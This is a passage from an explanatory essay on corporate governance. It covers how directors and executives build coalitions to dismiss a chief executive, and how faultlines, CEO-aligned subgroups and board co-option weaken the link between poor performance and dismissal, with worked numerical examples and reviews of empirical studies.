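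Lorsch recounts that at American Express in November 1992, Rollie Warner, the longest-serving independent director, had to get permission from James Robinson, the chairman and CEO, to address the board without him. Robinson left after the dinner that preceded the meeting, and Warner called for his immediate resignation. Warner had discussed his concerns beforehand with only three colleagues, all of whom he knew to be critical of Robinson. A majority of the 18-member board would have taken nine or ten votes, depending on whether Robinson was there. Most of the other directors supported Robinson, and the board compromised by letting him stay for a few months and lead the search for his successor.

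Lorsch presents this as a failed attempt at leadership, because Warner got many of his facts wrong and had not found out where his colleagues stood. Still, Robinson had agreed to go, so Warner got much of what he wanted. Because Warner was due to retire from the board within months, Robinson had little to threaten him with. This may explain why Warner was willing to speak out with so few allies.

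Sounding out more directors also raises the risk that the CEO finds out. Suppose, for illustration, that one private conversation in ten gets back to the CEO. On a board of nine, an organizer who needs four more votes runs a 34% risk of exposure, even if every colleague approached agrees to help. On a board of 18, where the organizer needs nine more, the risk is 61%. Even a director who means well may tell the CEO. Lorsch recalls a board whose members criticized the CEO openly in executive sessions, until one or two of them passed on the comments, hoping to be helpful. The CEO was upset and concluded that he had lost the board's confidence.

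Lorsch also describes a dismissal that succeeded, at a large company whose identity he disguises. In the early 2000s, federal officials suspected the company of accounting fraud. The lead director and the two other members of the audit committee persuaded the board to commission its own investigation, which took nine months and cost $75 million. Several senior executives lost their jobs, but the investigators found nothing against the CEO, and the directors disagreed about what to do. Some argued that removing him without evidence would damage a company he was running well. Others could not believe that such a hands-on manager had known nothing.

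The board's leaders talked informally, and the directors held two special meetings without the CEO. The leaders also met with him one on one, and he changed his story, saying that he had known about the accounting practices but thought the company was handling them legally. Two directors insisted on a meeting at which the whole board could question him. While they were arranging it, a former director reported seeing him in meetings where executives were apparently discussing the practices, and a memorandum surfaced showing that he had known the accounting was questionable. The directors confronted him with this evidence, asked him to leave the room and decided that he had to go.

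By then, they had all heard the same answers, so nobody had to guess what the others knew. But the case shows little about how directors agree to remove a CEO who is honest but mediocre. Directors have more room to argue about years of disappointing results than about whether someone lied, which a memorandum can settle.

In Britain, the chair is usually not the CEO, so the chair is the obvious person for directors to take their doubts to. McNulty and Pettigrew (1996), in *The Contribution, Power and Influence of Part-time Board Members*, interviewed 29 chairs and non-executive directors of large UK companies. The chairs relied mostly on assertiveness, using the authority of their position. The non-executives relied on persuasion and on forming coalitions, drawing on their expertise and their relationships inside and outside the boardroom. Both groups claimed influence over the hiring and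 firing of board members even outside crises, whereas Lorsch and MacIver had found that American directors' influence was concentrated in crises. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Power and Influence in and Around the Boardroom*, Pettigrew and McNulty (1995) argue that influence also takes the skill and will to use whatever power one has. A director seeking allies may therefore find that too few of the colleagues who agree are willing to act.

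Once someone speaks up in front of the whole board, a hidden majority can emerge within minutes. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the board of a small Denver health charity in the 1990s, where one member proposed running an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell and the seven other members were uncomfortable with the idea but sat through months of meetings about it without objecting. When Seawell finally objected, several others quickly agreed. The charity never recovered from the row that followed.

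Who speaks first also matters. In another of Lorsch's cases, from 1993, a CEO surprised the board by announcing that he had agreed to sell the company. Two of the six independent directors caught each other's eye and then objected, one after the other. Both chaired committees and had earned their colleagues' respect in earlier debates, and other independent directors soon joined them. The directors had apparently not sounded each other out privately beforehand.

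### Subgroups and faultlines

Researchers can rarely observe these conversations, so many try to predict from directors' characteristics who will side with whom. A subgroup is a set of directors on a board who resemble each other and differ from the rest, and so tend to take the same side. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1998 that groups are most likely to split when several differences divide their members in the same way, and called the resulting division a faultline. If the older directors are all American engineers and the younger ones are all European financiers, each difference reinforces the others.

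The two invented boards below are equally diverse. Each has three directors over 60, three engineers and three Americans.

| Director | Board with a strong faultline | Board with crossed traits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Over 60, engineer, American | Over 60, engineer, European |
| B | Over 60, engineer, American | Over 60, financier, American |
| C | Over 60, engineer, American | Under 60, engineer, American |
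| D | Under 60, financier, European | Under 60, financier, American |
| E | Under 60, financier, European | Under 60, engineer, European |
| F | Under 60, financier, European | Over 60, financier, European |

One common measure of a faultline's strength is

strength = variation between the subgroups / total variation on the board

Researchers first code each trait as a number, here 0 or 1. Total variation is the squared distance between each director's score and the board's average, summed over all directors and traits. Variation between subgroups is the same sum with each director's score replaced by their subgroup's average. A computer tries every way of dividing the board in two, usually with at least two people on each side, and keeps the split with the highest ratio of between-subgroup variation to total variation.

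Total variation is 4.5 on both boards. On the first, dividing A, B and C from D, E and F accounts for all of it, so the strength is 1. On the second, the best split accounts for only 1.83, which gives a strength of 0.41. Three splits tie for that score, one each by age, profession and nationality. Two directors on opposite sides by age may therefore be on the same side by profession, and there is no obvious basis for a lasting camp.

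The second board also shows a weakness of the measure, because it scores 0.41 despite having no real dividing line. The computer always finds a best split, and on a small board that split can account for much of the variation by chance. Researchers also have to choose which traits to include and how to weigh, say, a ten-year age gap against a difference in nationality. The directors might care more about something missing from the data, such as who opposed the last acquisition.

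Faultlines seem to affect how boards work. Esha Mendiratta and Sabina Tasheva Nielsen examined 262 S&P 500 companies from 2002 to 2015. Vlerick Business School's *Diverse boards with misaligned skills hurt business performance* reports their finding that directors who differ from the majority in both demographic traits and professional background are less likely to be heard. Companies with more cohesive boards had higher returns on assets. A Newswise summary adds that the disadvantage was smaller when minority directors' tenure and professional experience were closer to the CEO's. Such directors may work better with the CEO but may also be less willing to oppose him or her.

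According to Esade's *When board politics pick the boss*, research by Langan found that divided boards in which no subgroup can dominate often choose a newcomer as chair, because a newcomer has no loyalty to any faction. This choice might make it harder to organize a dismissal, because a new chair does not yet know which directors have doubts about the chief executive or which of them can keep a secret.

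### The chief executive's own subgroup

Jihae You, Taekjin Shin and Yunhyung Chung used the faultline idea to study dismissal directly. Their paper, which the Strategic Management Society introduces in *Powerful Board Allies Are a CEO's Best Weapon*, examines why some boards keep a CEO despite poor performance while others fire one who is doing well. Using data on S&P 500 boards from 1998 to 2018, they identified the directors who shared the CEO's social identities and called them the CEO subgroup. They then looked at how much power it had, since directors who resemble the CEO may be of little help if they have no influence over the other directors.

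CEOs with more powerful subgroups were less likely to be dismissed, and the effect was stronger when the company's performance was declining. A powerful subgroup therefore weakened the link between poor performance and dismissal, known as turnover-performance sensitivity. This is what we would expect if the subgroup were an alliance, because CEOs most need allies when the other directors have reason to dismiss them.

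A subgroup can protect a CEO even if it is well short of a majority. Suppose a nine-member board needs five votes to dismiss the CEO, who votes to stay. Everyone in the CEO's subgroup votes against dismissal, and each director outside it has an independent 80% chance of voting for it. If the CEO has no allies, the motion passes 94% of the time. With one ally, that falls to 85%, with two to 66%, and with three to 33%, because all five remaining directors must then agree. Four allies make dismissal impossible. Allies protect the CEO further if they can persuade some of the other directors.

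The calculation assumes that the allies vote as a bloc, which You and colleagues could only infer. Demographic similarity is a proxy for an alliance, and similar directors might be associated with a lower risk of dismissal for other reasons. Powerful directors may know the CEO's work better and have good reason to think the bad results will pass. A CEO with a strong record may also have had more say in who joined the board. In both cases, the CEO could keep the job without any director putting loyalty first.

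Influential friends who cannot save a CEO's job might still arrange a dignified exit that researchers record as voluntary. Some CEOs who appear to have been protected from dismissal could therefore have been forced out and spared only the embarrassment.

Voting records would be of limited use in identifying factions. Kim and Lee (2018), in *Friends in the Boardroom*, found that outside directors rarely dissented in votes, and that those who had opposed the CEO were more likely to leave the board. A unanimous vote can hide two well-organized camps if directors settle their differences before the meeting or decide not to raise them.

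### Directors who represent a constituency

On some boards, factions exist before the directors meet. Li and Hambrick (2005), in *Factional Groups*, use that term for groups whose members represent a few outside bodies, often just two, as when two companies each send managers to run a joint venture. Because the dividing line in such a group is already known, researchers don't need to compute it and can measure how much the two sides differ in other respects.

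Li and Hambrick argue that large demographic differences between factions lead to more quarrels, both about the work and personal. The members then stop working as a single team, and performance suffers. Li and Hambrick tested this on 71 groups of managers running joint ventures. These groups do not supervise a CEO, so the results are only indirect evidence about dismissal.

Dutch pension fund boards are closer to company boards, because their members traditionally represent employers on one side and employees or pensioners on the other. *A Tale of Two Factions* (Haan, Postma and colleagues, 2012) studied 313 of these boards. Where the two sides differed more demographically, they were more likely to handle conflict competitively and somewhat less likely to handle it cooperatively. The study also measured whether those involved perceived subgroups on their board, and found that demographic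 differences affected how the board handled conflict through this perception. This is better evidence than age or nationality alone because it includes what people noticed about their own board, though it doesn't show who voted with whom.

*A Tale of Two Factions* (Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues, 2015) argues that researchers who study diversity need to recognize that board members often arrive as delegates of particular interest groups. A delegate who opposes the CEO may have less to fear from the CEO than other directors do, and more to fear from the group that sent them. When a director privately sounds out a delegate, word may also spread further, because the delegate might consult that group before answering. But members of the same faction already know whom to approach, and may be able to promise several votes at once.

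If two equal factions back different sides, neither has the majority needed to dismiss the chief executive unless at least one member crosses over. Crossing over may be harder when members of the other side have a different employer and are also older, richer or from another country. The Dutch study found that these demographic differences did less to produce destructive conflict on boards that were more "reflexive", meaning roughly that members stopped to discuss how they worked together.

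Ordinary company boards can also be divided in this way. *Board Task-related Faultlines and Firm Performance*, a study of boards on which executives and non-executives share responsibility, treats those two groups as factions that exist from the start. It recommends informal meetings and more emphasis on the board's common identity to limit the damage. Both might make the board happier, but they could also bring non-executives closer to the managers they may one day have to dismiss.

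## Executives who turn against the chief executive

Senior executives risk more than outside directors do when they oppose a chief executive who survives, because the CEO can usually fire them. But they have more to offer a coalition. They know which warnings the CEO ignored, one of them may be able to take over, and any who sit on the board have a vote. Del Sordo (2025), in *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance*, recounts how Gerald Hassell and other executives at the bank BNY Mellon in 2011 challenged recent missteps by the CEO, Robert Kelly, persuaded the board that change was needed and showed how to bring it about. The board, which also disliked Kelly's abrasive style, replaced him with Hassell.

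### How the chance of promotion changes the sums

The model by Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu leaves out the possibility that an insider wants the CEO's job. In the earlier worked example, a director on a board of five with a bad private signal about the CEO, accurate 70% of the time, would vote for dismissal only if the penalty for dissent, C, was below about 0.25G, where G is the loss from having a bad CEO. Suppose this director is an executive who has an even chance of becoming CEO if the vote succeeds and values the job at 2G. The expected gain from casting the deciding vote rises from 0.2G to 1.2G, and the limit on C rises to about 1.5G. C is also larger for executives, so promotion must be both likely and valuable to outweigh the risk.

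The same ambition makes the executive a less reliable witness. If the executive's signal is good, replacing the CEO raises the chance of having a bad one by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.2G. The chance of promotion is still worth G, so the executive gains by voting out a CEO they think is good. Outside directors who understand this will want to hear the same complaints from someone who has no chance of getting the job.

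### Whether a CEO's power hardens or circulates

Two competing theories describe what happens to a CEO's position over time. In the first, power becomes institutionalized. The CEO gathers allies, people get used to the CEO's way of running the company, and removal becomes less likely each year. In the second, power circulates. Opponents accumulate, the strategy that won the CEO the job becomes dated, and rivals inside the company use its problems to argue for a change.

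*Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power* (Ocasio, 1994) compared the two theories using CEO successions at US industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. It used event history analysis, which estimates the rate at which CEOs still in office leave. If ten of 100 CEOs leave in their first year and nine of the remaining 90 leave in their second, the rate is 10% in both years.

Ocasio found that the rate of succession rose during a CEO's first decade, as circulation theory predicts, and then declined slowly, as institutionalization theory predicts. Rivals therefore seem to have had their best chance around the tenth year, when a CEO's strategy was old but their position was not yet secure.

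Both halves of the curve have other possible explanations. The later decline could occur even if no CEO ever became more powerful. If half of all new CEOs were weak, with a 20% chance of leaving each year, and half were strong, with a 5% chance, the overall rate would start at 12.5% and fall to about 7% after ten years because most of the weak ones would have left. This sorting cannot explain the earlier rise, but retirement could, because successions include retirements and CEOs get closer to retirement age every year.

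Later data show forced exits declining from early in a CEO's tenure, but Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of that decline to misclassification, so the data are weak evidence against the early rise that Ocasio found.

There is better evidence that CEOs gain formal power as they stay. Graham, Kim and Leary's *CEO-Board Dynamics* uses records from 1920 to 2011 to follow the same companies and CEOs over time. Boards became more independent when the CEO changed. As the new CEO's tenure lengthened, boards became less independent and the CEO became more likely to chair the board. The loss of independence was greater after good performance, so successful CEOs may be bargaining for more power and keeping their jobs because of their success.

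Ocasio found that economic adversity led to successions when combined with long prior board tenure and a large board. This counts against Jensen's and Yermack's view that CEOs find large boards easier to control. In bad conditions, having more inside directors also made succession more likely, contrary to what most scholars then believed. This seems to conflict with Weisbach's finding in favour of outsiders.

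The two findings are compatible if insiders act according to their own prospects. An executive who expects the CEO to survive has good reason to stay loyal. Once the company is in trouble and the CEO looks likely to go, the same executive may do better by joining the CEO's opponents early, before the board looks elsewhere for a successor. Ocasio also counted all successions, so some of these insiders may simply have made it easier for a CEO to retire.

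A more recent study supports the idea that bad results give opponents an opening. Del Sordo examined 1,301 dismissals at S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2021 using necessary condition analysis, which looks for performance levels at which dismissals hardly ever occur. CEOs typically lost their jobs only when total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) was in the bottom half of its range, even when the stated reason was misconduct. Poor returns may therefore make a board willing to act, while the decision itself depends on other things, including whether anyone is ready to challenge the CEO.

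The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the bottom half of the range can include most companies. The range runs from the lowest return in the data to the highest, so a few very high returns can raise its midpoint above most of the others.

Rivals may also disagree with the CEO about what the company should do. *The circulation of corporate control* (Ocasio and Kim, 1999) examined whether new CEOs at large US manufacturers from 1981 to 1992 had made their careers in finance, production or another part of the business. It describes the choice of a CEO as both an ideological struggle and a political contest. A production chief who wants the finance-trained CEO's job can present the challenge as a case for building better products, and may believe it. This makes it hard for outside directors to tell an honest warning about strategy from a bid for power.

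### Dismissals that put an insider in charge

If executives help to bring down CEOs, they should often be among those who benefit. Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Power dynamics within top management and their impacts on CEO dismissal*, therefore studied dismissals in which the next CEO came from inside the company. They followed 387 large US corporations over time and proposed that four things affect the risk:

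- whether the CEO came from outside the company
- how long the CEO has been in office
- the presence of inside directors other than the CEO
- how much of the company its senior executives own

Whether executives have a motive and the means to act against a CEO depends partly on whether the CEO came from outside the company, how many shares the executives own and whether they sit on the board. A CEO hired from outside may have taken a job that several executives wanted, and has had little time to win their loyalty. Executives with large shareholdings lose money under a bad CEO, so they have much to gain from a dismissal. Those who sit on the board see the outside directors regularly and can talk to them without the CEO's permission. Shen and Cannella concluded that senior executives often play an important role in CEO dismissals.

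Dismissal followed by inside succession is a problematic outcome to study because it combines two decisions, firing the CEO and choosing a successor. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies have several inside directors on each board, and another 100 have none except the CEO. Ten companies in each group fire the CEO for reasons unrelated to the other executives. Boards in the first group know their internal candidates well, and eight of the ten promote one, compared with four of the ten in the second group. Dismissal followed by inside succession is then twice as common in the first group, even though no executive there caused a dismissal. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that inside directors also raise the overall rate of dismissal.

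A second study by Del Sordo gives some idea of what happens to executives who take over in this way. It covers 303 CEO successions at S&P 1500 companies between 2010 and 2020, and 56 of the new CEOs were dismissed within three years. Del Sordo looked for combinations of circumstances in which new CEOs were reliably dismissed early, or reliably not dismissed early. BNY Mellon is an example of one of the second kind, which Del Sordo calls a power contest. An insider whose skills differed from the old CEO's took over, the company did well in the following year, and the old CEO did not stay on as chair.

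None of the new CEOs who fitted this pattern was dismissed early, but there were only about ten of them. Since 82% of all the new CEOs in the study avoided early dismissal, ten chosen at random would all have avoided it about 13% of the time. The pattern also includes good early performance, which protects any CEO.

More evidence supports the result on predecessors. In two of the three combinations that led to early dismissal, the previous CEO had stayed on as chair. At Ralph Lauren, the founder stepped down as chief executive but remained chairman and chief creative officer, and his successor, Stefan Larsson, left after they disagreed about how the company should evolve. An executive thinking of joining a revolt therefore has to consider whether the CEO will also leave the board, which the other directors usually cannot force.

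### A replacement already on the board

An executive can also make dismissal more likely without plotting, by being an obvious successor. In *CEOs under Fire* (2013), the finance scholar Shawn Mobbs studied inside directors who were credible replacements for the CEO. He took seats on other companies' boards as a sign that the market valued them. When such a director was present, forced turnover was more closely tied to accounting performance.

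Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's condition for honest discussion suggests why. The limit on *r*C/G, where *r* is the risk of a leak, rises with *D*, the CEO's chance of being bad minus a replacement's. In the earlier example with five directors besides the CEO, an unknown replacement was 50% likely to be bad and the limit was 0.59. If the directors have watched an executive for years and think this person is only 20% likely to be bad, *D* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the limit rises to about 1.47. Every director then has more reason to speak honestly, including those with nothing to gain personally.

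Del Sordo's study of 1,301 dismissals found little evidence that a poor return on assets, a standard accounting measure, was necessary for dismissal. This is compatible with Mobbs, because Del Sordo looked for a level of profitability above which CEOs are safe at S&P 1500 companies in general, while Mobbs compared boards that had a credible replacement with boards that did not. Directors with an obvious successor could respond to falling profits while most other boards wait for the share price to fall.

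The more serious objection is that the board may have made the successor a director because it already planned to dismiss the CEO. Directors who have lost confidence in a CEO might promote a promising executive to the board and watch how he or she performs before dismissing the CEO. The promotion would then signal the coming dismissal without causing it.

This could explain even the closer link with accounting results. A profitable company usually promotes an heir because the CEO is about to retire, while an unprofitable one may do so because the board wants the CEO out. Among companies with an heir on the board, dismissals would then be concentrated where profits were poor, whether or not the heir's presence made directors more willing to dismiss the CEO.

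Knowing when executives joined the board would help to separate the two explanations. An executive who joined several years before profits fell is unlikely to have been put there to replace a failing CEO. If dismissals still followed poor profits more closely on boards with such executives, grooming would be a much less convincing explanation. Ocasio's result is somewhat harder to explain by grooming, because it concerns the number of inside directors, and a board preparing for a dismissal needs only one or two candidates. Grooming also fits the BNY Mellon case poorly, since Del Sordo describes executives who went to the board to argue against the CEO.

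Even a board that has planned the dismissal and groomed a successor for a year still needs that person to accept the job and keep the plan secret. An executive who expects an orderly succession in two years may prefer to wait, or to warn the CEO.

### Executives who do not owe their place to the CEO

Most senior executives are not on the board, but they can still restrain a CEO. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, call a top executive independent if they joined the company before the CEO was appointed. They reason that a CEO helps choose senior staff, and that the people chosen will tend to share the CEO's preferences or feel they owe the CEO a favour. If a CEO took office in 2010 and the other four top executives joined in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2014, half of those four are independent.

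The share of executives who joined the company before the CEO falls automatically as the CEO's tenure lengthens, and it is usually lower under CEOs from outside, who often bring their own team. Landier and colleagues therefore estimated the expected share from the CEO's tenure, the executives' seniority and similar factors, and studied how far the actual share differed from it. Their data covered large US companies from 1992 to 2002.

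Companies with more executives hired under the CEO than expected were less profitable. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a return on assets about 1.5 percentage points lower. Four years after acquisitions worth more than $300 million, shareholders of the buyers with more independent executives had lost about 15% on average, after adjusting for market movements, compared with almost 30% at the other buyers. Accounting for board independence did not change the results. *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013), the published version, reports the same two patterns.

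In the proposed mechanism, executives resist a plan without openly revolting. They can work on it half-heartedly, alter their orders slightly or exaggerate the difficulties, and a CEO who expects this will avoid projects they dislike. This may stall good plans as well as bad ones.

Landier and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that independent executives cause better results. Executives might leave because they can see that the company is about to do badly, and the CEO would then replace them with new people. But the researchers found that changes in the make-up of the executive team tended to come before changes in performance, even with a gap of two years. This is evidence against bad results driving the departures, but weaker evidence against executives leaving because they foresaw trouble long in advance.

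The measure is crude. It counts someone who joined in 2002 as independent even if the CEO later promoted them from a junior post to finance director. More than a third of the yearly observations include the joining date of only one executive.

None of this shows whether independent executives make a CEO's dismissal more likely. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) comes closer, because it covers what happened to CEOs after the discovery of fraud. CEOs who had appointed more of their top executives and directors were more likely to commit fraud, less likely to be caught and less likely to lose their jobs if they were. CPA Practice Advisor (2013), a trade publication, reported from an earlier version of the research that CEOs who had appointed all four of the other top executives were 30% less likely to be fired after the discovery than those who had appointed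 none.

Loyal executives could produce this result by keeping quiet, since outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers. In the accounting scandal that Lorsch describes, the board could not agree to remove the CEO until a memorandum contradicting him surfaced. But a CEO trusted to choose the whole senior team may already have had a better record or more influence over the board, and either could have saved the CEO's job without the executives' help.

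## Directors appointed by the chief executive

CEOs influence who joins the board as well as who becomes an executive. At large American companies a committee of independent directors now handles nominations, but the CEO can still suggest candidates, meet them and object to them. Directors may later have to decide whether to dismiss the CEO who helped bring them in.

### How success earns a friendlier board

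Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, use bargaining to explain why directors would let a CEO weaken their oversight. Whenever a seat falls vacant, the CEO and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who should fill it. The CEO's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he or she is compared with possible successors.

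In the model, the directors first see the company's results and form a view of the CEO's ability. They then bargain with the CEO over pay and how independent the board will be. After that they can investigate the CEO further, though this is a burden on them, and dismiss the CEO if they find something bad. Less independent directors are less inclined to investigate.

Success gives a CEO leverage over the board, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a good CEO is worth $100 million to the company, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of all replacements are good. If the directors are 90% sure that their CEO is good, losing the CEO would cost the company $40 million on average. An investigation that revealed whether the CEO was good would be worth only $5 million, because there is a 90% chance that the directors would keep the CEO anyway. If they are only 60% sure, losing the CEO would cost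 $10 million and the investigation would be worth $20 million. The board of a successful CEO therefore risks more by quarrelling over a vacant seat and gains less by filling it with someone who asks hard questions.

Giving way to a successful CEO can therefore be reasonable at the time. But a director may serve for ten years, and the good results may not last that long. Bad results weaken the CEO's bargaining power, and Hermalin and Weisbach's 2003 survey cites evidence that boards tend to add outside directors after poor performance. The CEO's earlier appointees are still on the board, however, and help choose the new directors.

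Hermalin and Weisbach list eight predictions of their model and think the evidence strongly supports five. These include a decline in board independence over a CEO's tenure, and a closer link between performance and dismissal on more independent boards. They knew of no tests of the other three. One is that the share price should fall when a board fires a CEO over something only the directors knew, and rise when it acts on public information.

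They also cite more direct signs of bargaining. Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack found in 1999 that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the CEO sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Malcolm Baker and Paul Gompers found that companies going public had more insiders on their boards when the CEO had served longer or controlled more votes, and fewer when a venture capital firm with a strong reputation had invested.

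The model treats the board as a single party, which is its main weakness for studying coalitions. Hermalin and Weisbach acknowledge this and point out that a real CEO can play one group of directors against another. A CEO may need to win over only a few directors, since even three firm allies on a board of nine can make dismissal unlikely.

### Counting the CEO's appointees

Coles and colleagues proposed a simple measure of how far a CEO has shaped the board. Co-option is the share of directors who were appointed after the CEO took office:

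co-option = directors who joined after the CEO took office / all directors

A second version gives more weight to directors who have served longer, on the assumption that their influence grows with time:

tenure-weighted co-option = total years served by directors who joined after the CEO took office / total years served by all directors

The invented board below has seven seats. Its CEO joined the board as finance director six years ago and became CEO a year later.

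| Director | Years on the board | Independent | Joined after the CEO took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 6 | No | No |
| A | 12 | Yes | No |
| B | 9 | Yes | No |
| C | 8 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| F (finance director) | 1 | No | Yes |

Three of the seven directors joined after the CEO took office, so co-option is 3/7, or 0.43. Those three have served seven years between them, out of 42 for the whole board, so tenure-weighted co-option is 7/42, or 0.17. Five directors, or 71%, are independent. These figures are close to the medians for large American boards in Coles and colleagues' data, which were 0.44, 0.17 and 71%.

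Suppose A and B then retire and two new independent directors replace them. Two years after the first count, when the newcomers have each served a year, co-option has risen to 5/7, or 0.71, and the tenure-weighted figure to 15/33, or 0.45. The board is still 71% independent. But if the CEO votes to stay, dismissal takes four of the other six votes, so C now needs the support of three of the CEO's appointees, whereas A, B and C together needed only one.

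Even a modest difference in directors' willingness to dismiss the CEO can then substantially change the chance of dismissal. Suppose that after a terrible year each director who predates the CEO has an 80% chance of voting for dismissal, each appointee has a 50% chance, and all vote independently. The motion would pass 65% of the time on the original board and 44% of the time on the later one.

The measure only records whether each director joined before or after the CEO, so it can overstate or understate loyalty. A director whom a hostile investor forced onto the board counts as the CEO's appointee. If a founder has always run the company, the score is close to 1 no matter who chose the directors, which makes co-option hard to interpret at young companies, including some AI labs. Conversely, a director who joined before the CEO may have campaigned for the CEO's appointment and be reluctant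 to admit a mistake.

### Co-option and the response to bad results

Coles and colleagues applied the measure to S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, a sample of about 18,000 company-years. Average co-option was 0.47, meaning that on average nearly half of a company's directors had joined the board after the CEO took office. The tenure-weighted average was lower, at 0.31, because those directors had served for less time than the others.

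The researchers estimated how strongly a CEO's chance of being forced out depended on the company's share-price return over the previous year, relative to the market's. This turnover-performance sensitivity is more negative when poor returns matter more. It was −1.331 on a board with average co-option, meaning the share of directors who joined after the CEO. It was −0.476, or about two-thirds weaker, on a board where co-option was one standard deviation higher (0.32, or roughly three seats on a nine-member board). If every director had joined after the CEO, it was −0.092, so returns hardly mattered.

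Dismissal depended more on returns where independent directors who predated the CEO held more of the seats, and less where those who had joined later held more. The overall share of independent directors had no clear effect on this sensitivity. Earlier studies combined the two groups, which might explain why they found so little consistent benefit from independent directors.

Fear of losing the seat should affect all of these directors, because the CEO can try to keep any of them off the next slate. If appointment itself makes a difference, the reason is probably gratitude, friendship, or the CEO's preference for people who already share the CEO's views.

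CEO pay was also about 7% higher, or some $345,000 a year, when board co-option was one standard deviation higher. There was no sign that this pay depended more on performance. Companies with more co-opted boards also invested slightly more in buildings and equipment.

In the estimates, more co-option went with more forced exits at companies whose returns matched the market's. The coefficients imply a smaller gap in the same direction at companies whose share prices had collapsed. This is probably partly a matter of timing. Within any one company, co-option is near its highest just before a CEO leaves and near its lowest just after a new one arrives, so departures of any kind tend to coincide with high co-option. The safer conclusion is that forced exits followed returns less closely on co-opted boards. According to a later review, however, a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues found that such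 boards were less likely to dismiss the CEO.

### What else could weaken the link

The longer a CEO stays, the more directors join after the CEO, so co-option could simply be a sign of long tenure. Coles and colleagues included tenure in all their estimates. They also calculated the co-option expected from each CEO's tenure and tested whether the difference between actual and expected co-option still mattered. It did, but for the simple measure the result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. When they also allowed seven other features, such as board size and the CEO's shareholding, to affect sensitivity, that result was no longer significant, while the result for the tenure-weighted measure remained significant.

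Another test left out co-option and used only tenure. Tenure did not predict higher pay or investment, which suggests that co-option measures something different. But tenure did predict a weaker link between returns and dismissal, as co-option had, so the test distinguishes the two least clearly for dismissal.

The researchers also considered whether new directors might be slow to react because they were inexperienced rather than loyal. Adding directors' average time on the board to the analysis made little difference to the results.

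A more serious problem is that they used age to identify dismissals, with 60 as the cut-off. Suppose 100 CEOs aged 55 and 100 aged 62 all have a disastrous year, and boards push out ten from each group. The data would show ten forced exits in the first group and none in the second. The older CEOs have probably been in office longer and so have more co-opted boards, which would seem to ignore bad results even though they had acted just as often. Controlling for tenure removes only part of this bias, because CEOs with the same tenure can be of very different ages. Repeating the study with Gentry and colleagues' hand-coded dismissals would be a better test.

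The bargaining model suggests another explanation, which doesn't involve loyalty. Suppose a bad year is twice as likely under a bad CEO as under a good one. A board that was 90% sure its CEO was good would still be 82% sure after one bad year, and would keep the CEO if a replacement were only 50% likely to be good. A board that was 60% sure would fall to 43% and should dismiss its CEO. If the first CEO had also gained a say over appointments because of a good record, researchers would find that the first board had more co-opted directors and responded less to bad results, even though neither had caused the other. Hermalin and Weisbach raise the same objection to studies that link friendly boards to high pay. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies but not changes in a CEO's reputation.

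Co-option can rise because a CEO is successful, so the study used an increase that had a different cause, the 2002 stock-exchange rules that called for a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short tended to add new independent directors. These directors all joined after the CEO and so counted as co-opted, so the reform increased co-option even though it was intended to make boards more independent.

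The reforms made other changes, such as requiring directors to meet without management. Coles and colleagues therefore used companies that already had an independent majority to estimate the effects of those changes, and subtracted them. In the resulting estimate, co-option still weakened the link between returns and dismissal. The estimate was more than four times as large as the original, but so imprecise that its 95% margin of error includes zero.

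It is also unclear whether CEOs chose these directors, because the same reforms gave nominations to independent committees. The proportion of companies where the CEO sat on the nominating committee, or where there was no committee, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. If newcomers still made boards more tolerant of bad results, either CEOs had kept considerable informal influence or their influence was not the cause. Coles and colleagues also found that having a CEO on the nominating committee, or having no committee, did not itself predict how closely dismissal followed returns. This counts against the idea that the power to appoint directors protects a CEO, although a committee seat may be a poor guide to who chooses them.

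There is reasonably good evidence that boards with many of the CEO's appointees respond less to poor returns, but much weaker evidence that the appointments cause this.

### The case for protecting a chief executive

A board that is less likely to dismiss a CEO after bad results is not always failing. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2025) reviewed 30 articles published between 2002 and 2023 and found two opposing views. The more favourable view is that a CEO who fears dismissal after a poor year will avoid slow, risky projects such as research, and that sympathetic directors give the CEO time. A 2016 study in the review found that companies with a larger share of co-opted directors spent more on research and development.

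In preliminary work that they did not present in detail, Coles and colleagues found that co-option tended to be higher at companies that depended heavily on research or on knowledge specific to the business. Among those companies, higher co-option also went with higher market value relative to assets.

Most of the other findings Hasan and Miah describe are less favourable to co-opted boards. Studies have linked these boards to misconduct, manipulated earnings and fewer rules for reclaiming executives' bonuses. One found more misstatements in company accounts where the audit committee included more of the CEO's appointees. These outcomes seem unlikely to help long-term projects. Higher research spending is not clearly a benefit either, because a CEO whom nobody questions can waste money on research as easily as on acquisitions.

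The review surveys the field without testing which view is right or combining the results statistically. Its keyword search picked up at least one unrelated article, on the co-option of British faith-based organizations by neoliberal politics. The review also left out most articles that nobody had yet cited.

The best argument for patience with a CEO may be an argument for protecting the board rather than the CEO. Fisman et al., in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, distinguish between these two kinds of protection and find evidence that limiting shareholders' power over directors can improve decisions about whom to fire. Directors who don't have to worry about an angry investor can wait out a bad quarter if they think the strategy is sound, and they can also dismiss a CEO whom the market still likes. A board filled with the CEO's appointees may be just as patient but no more willing to dismiss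 the CEO when patience is a mistake.

### When the person who appointed them leaves

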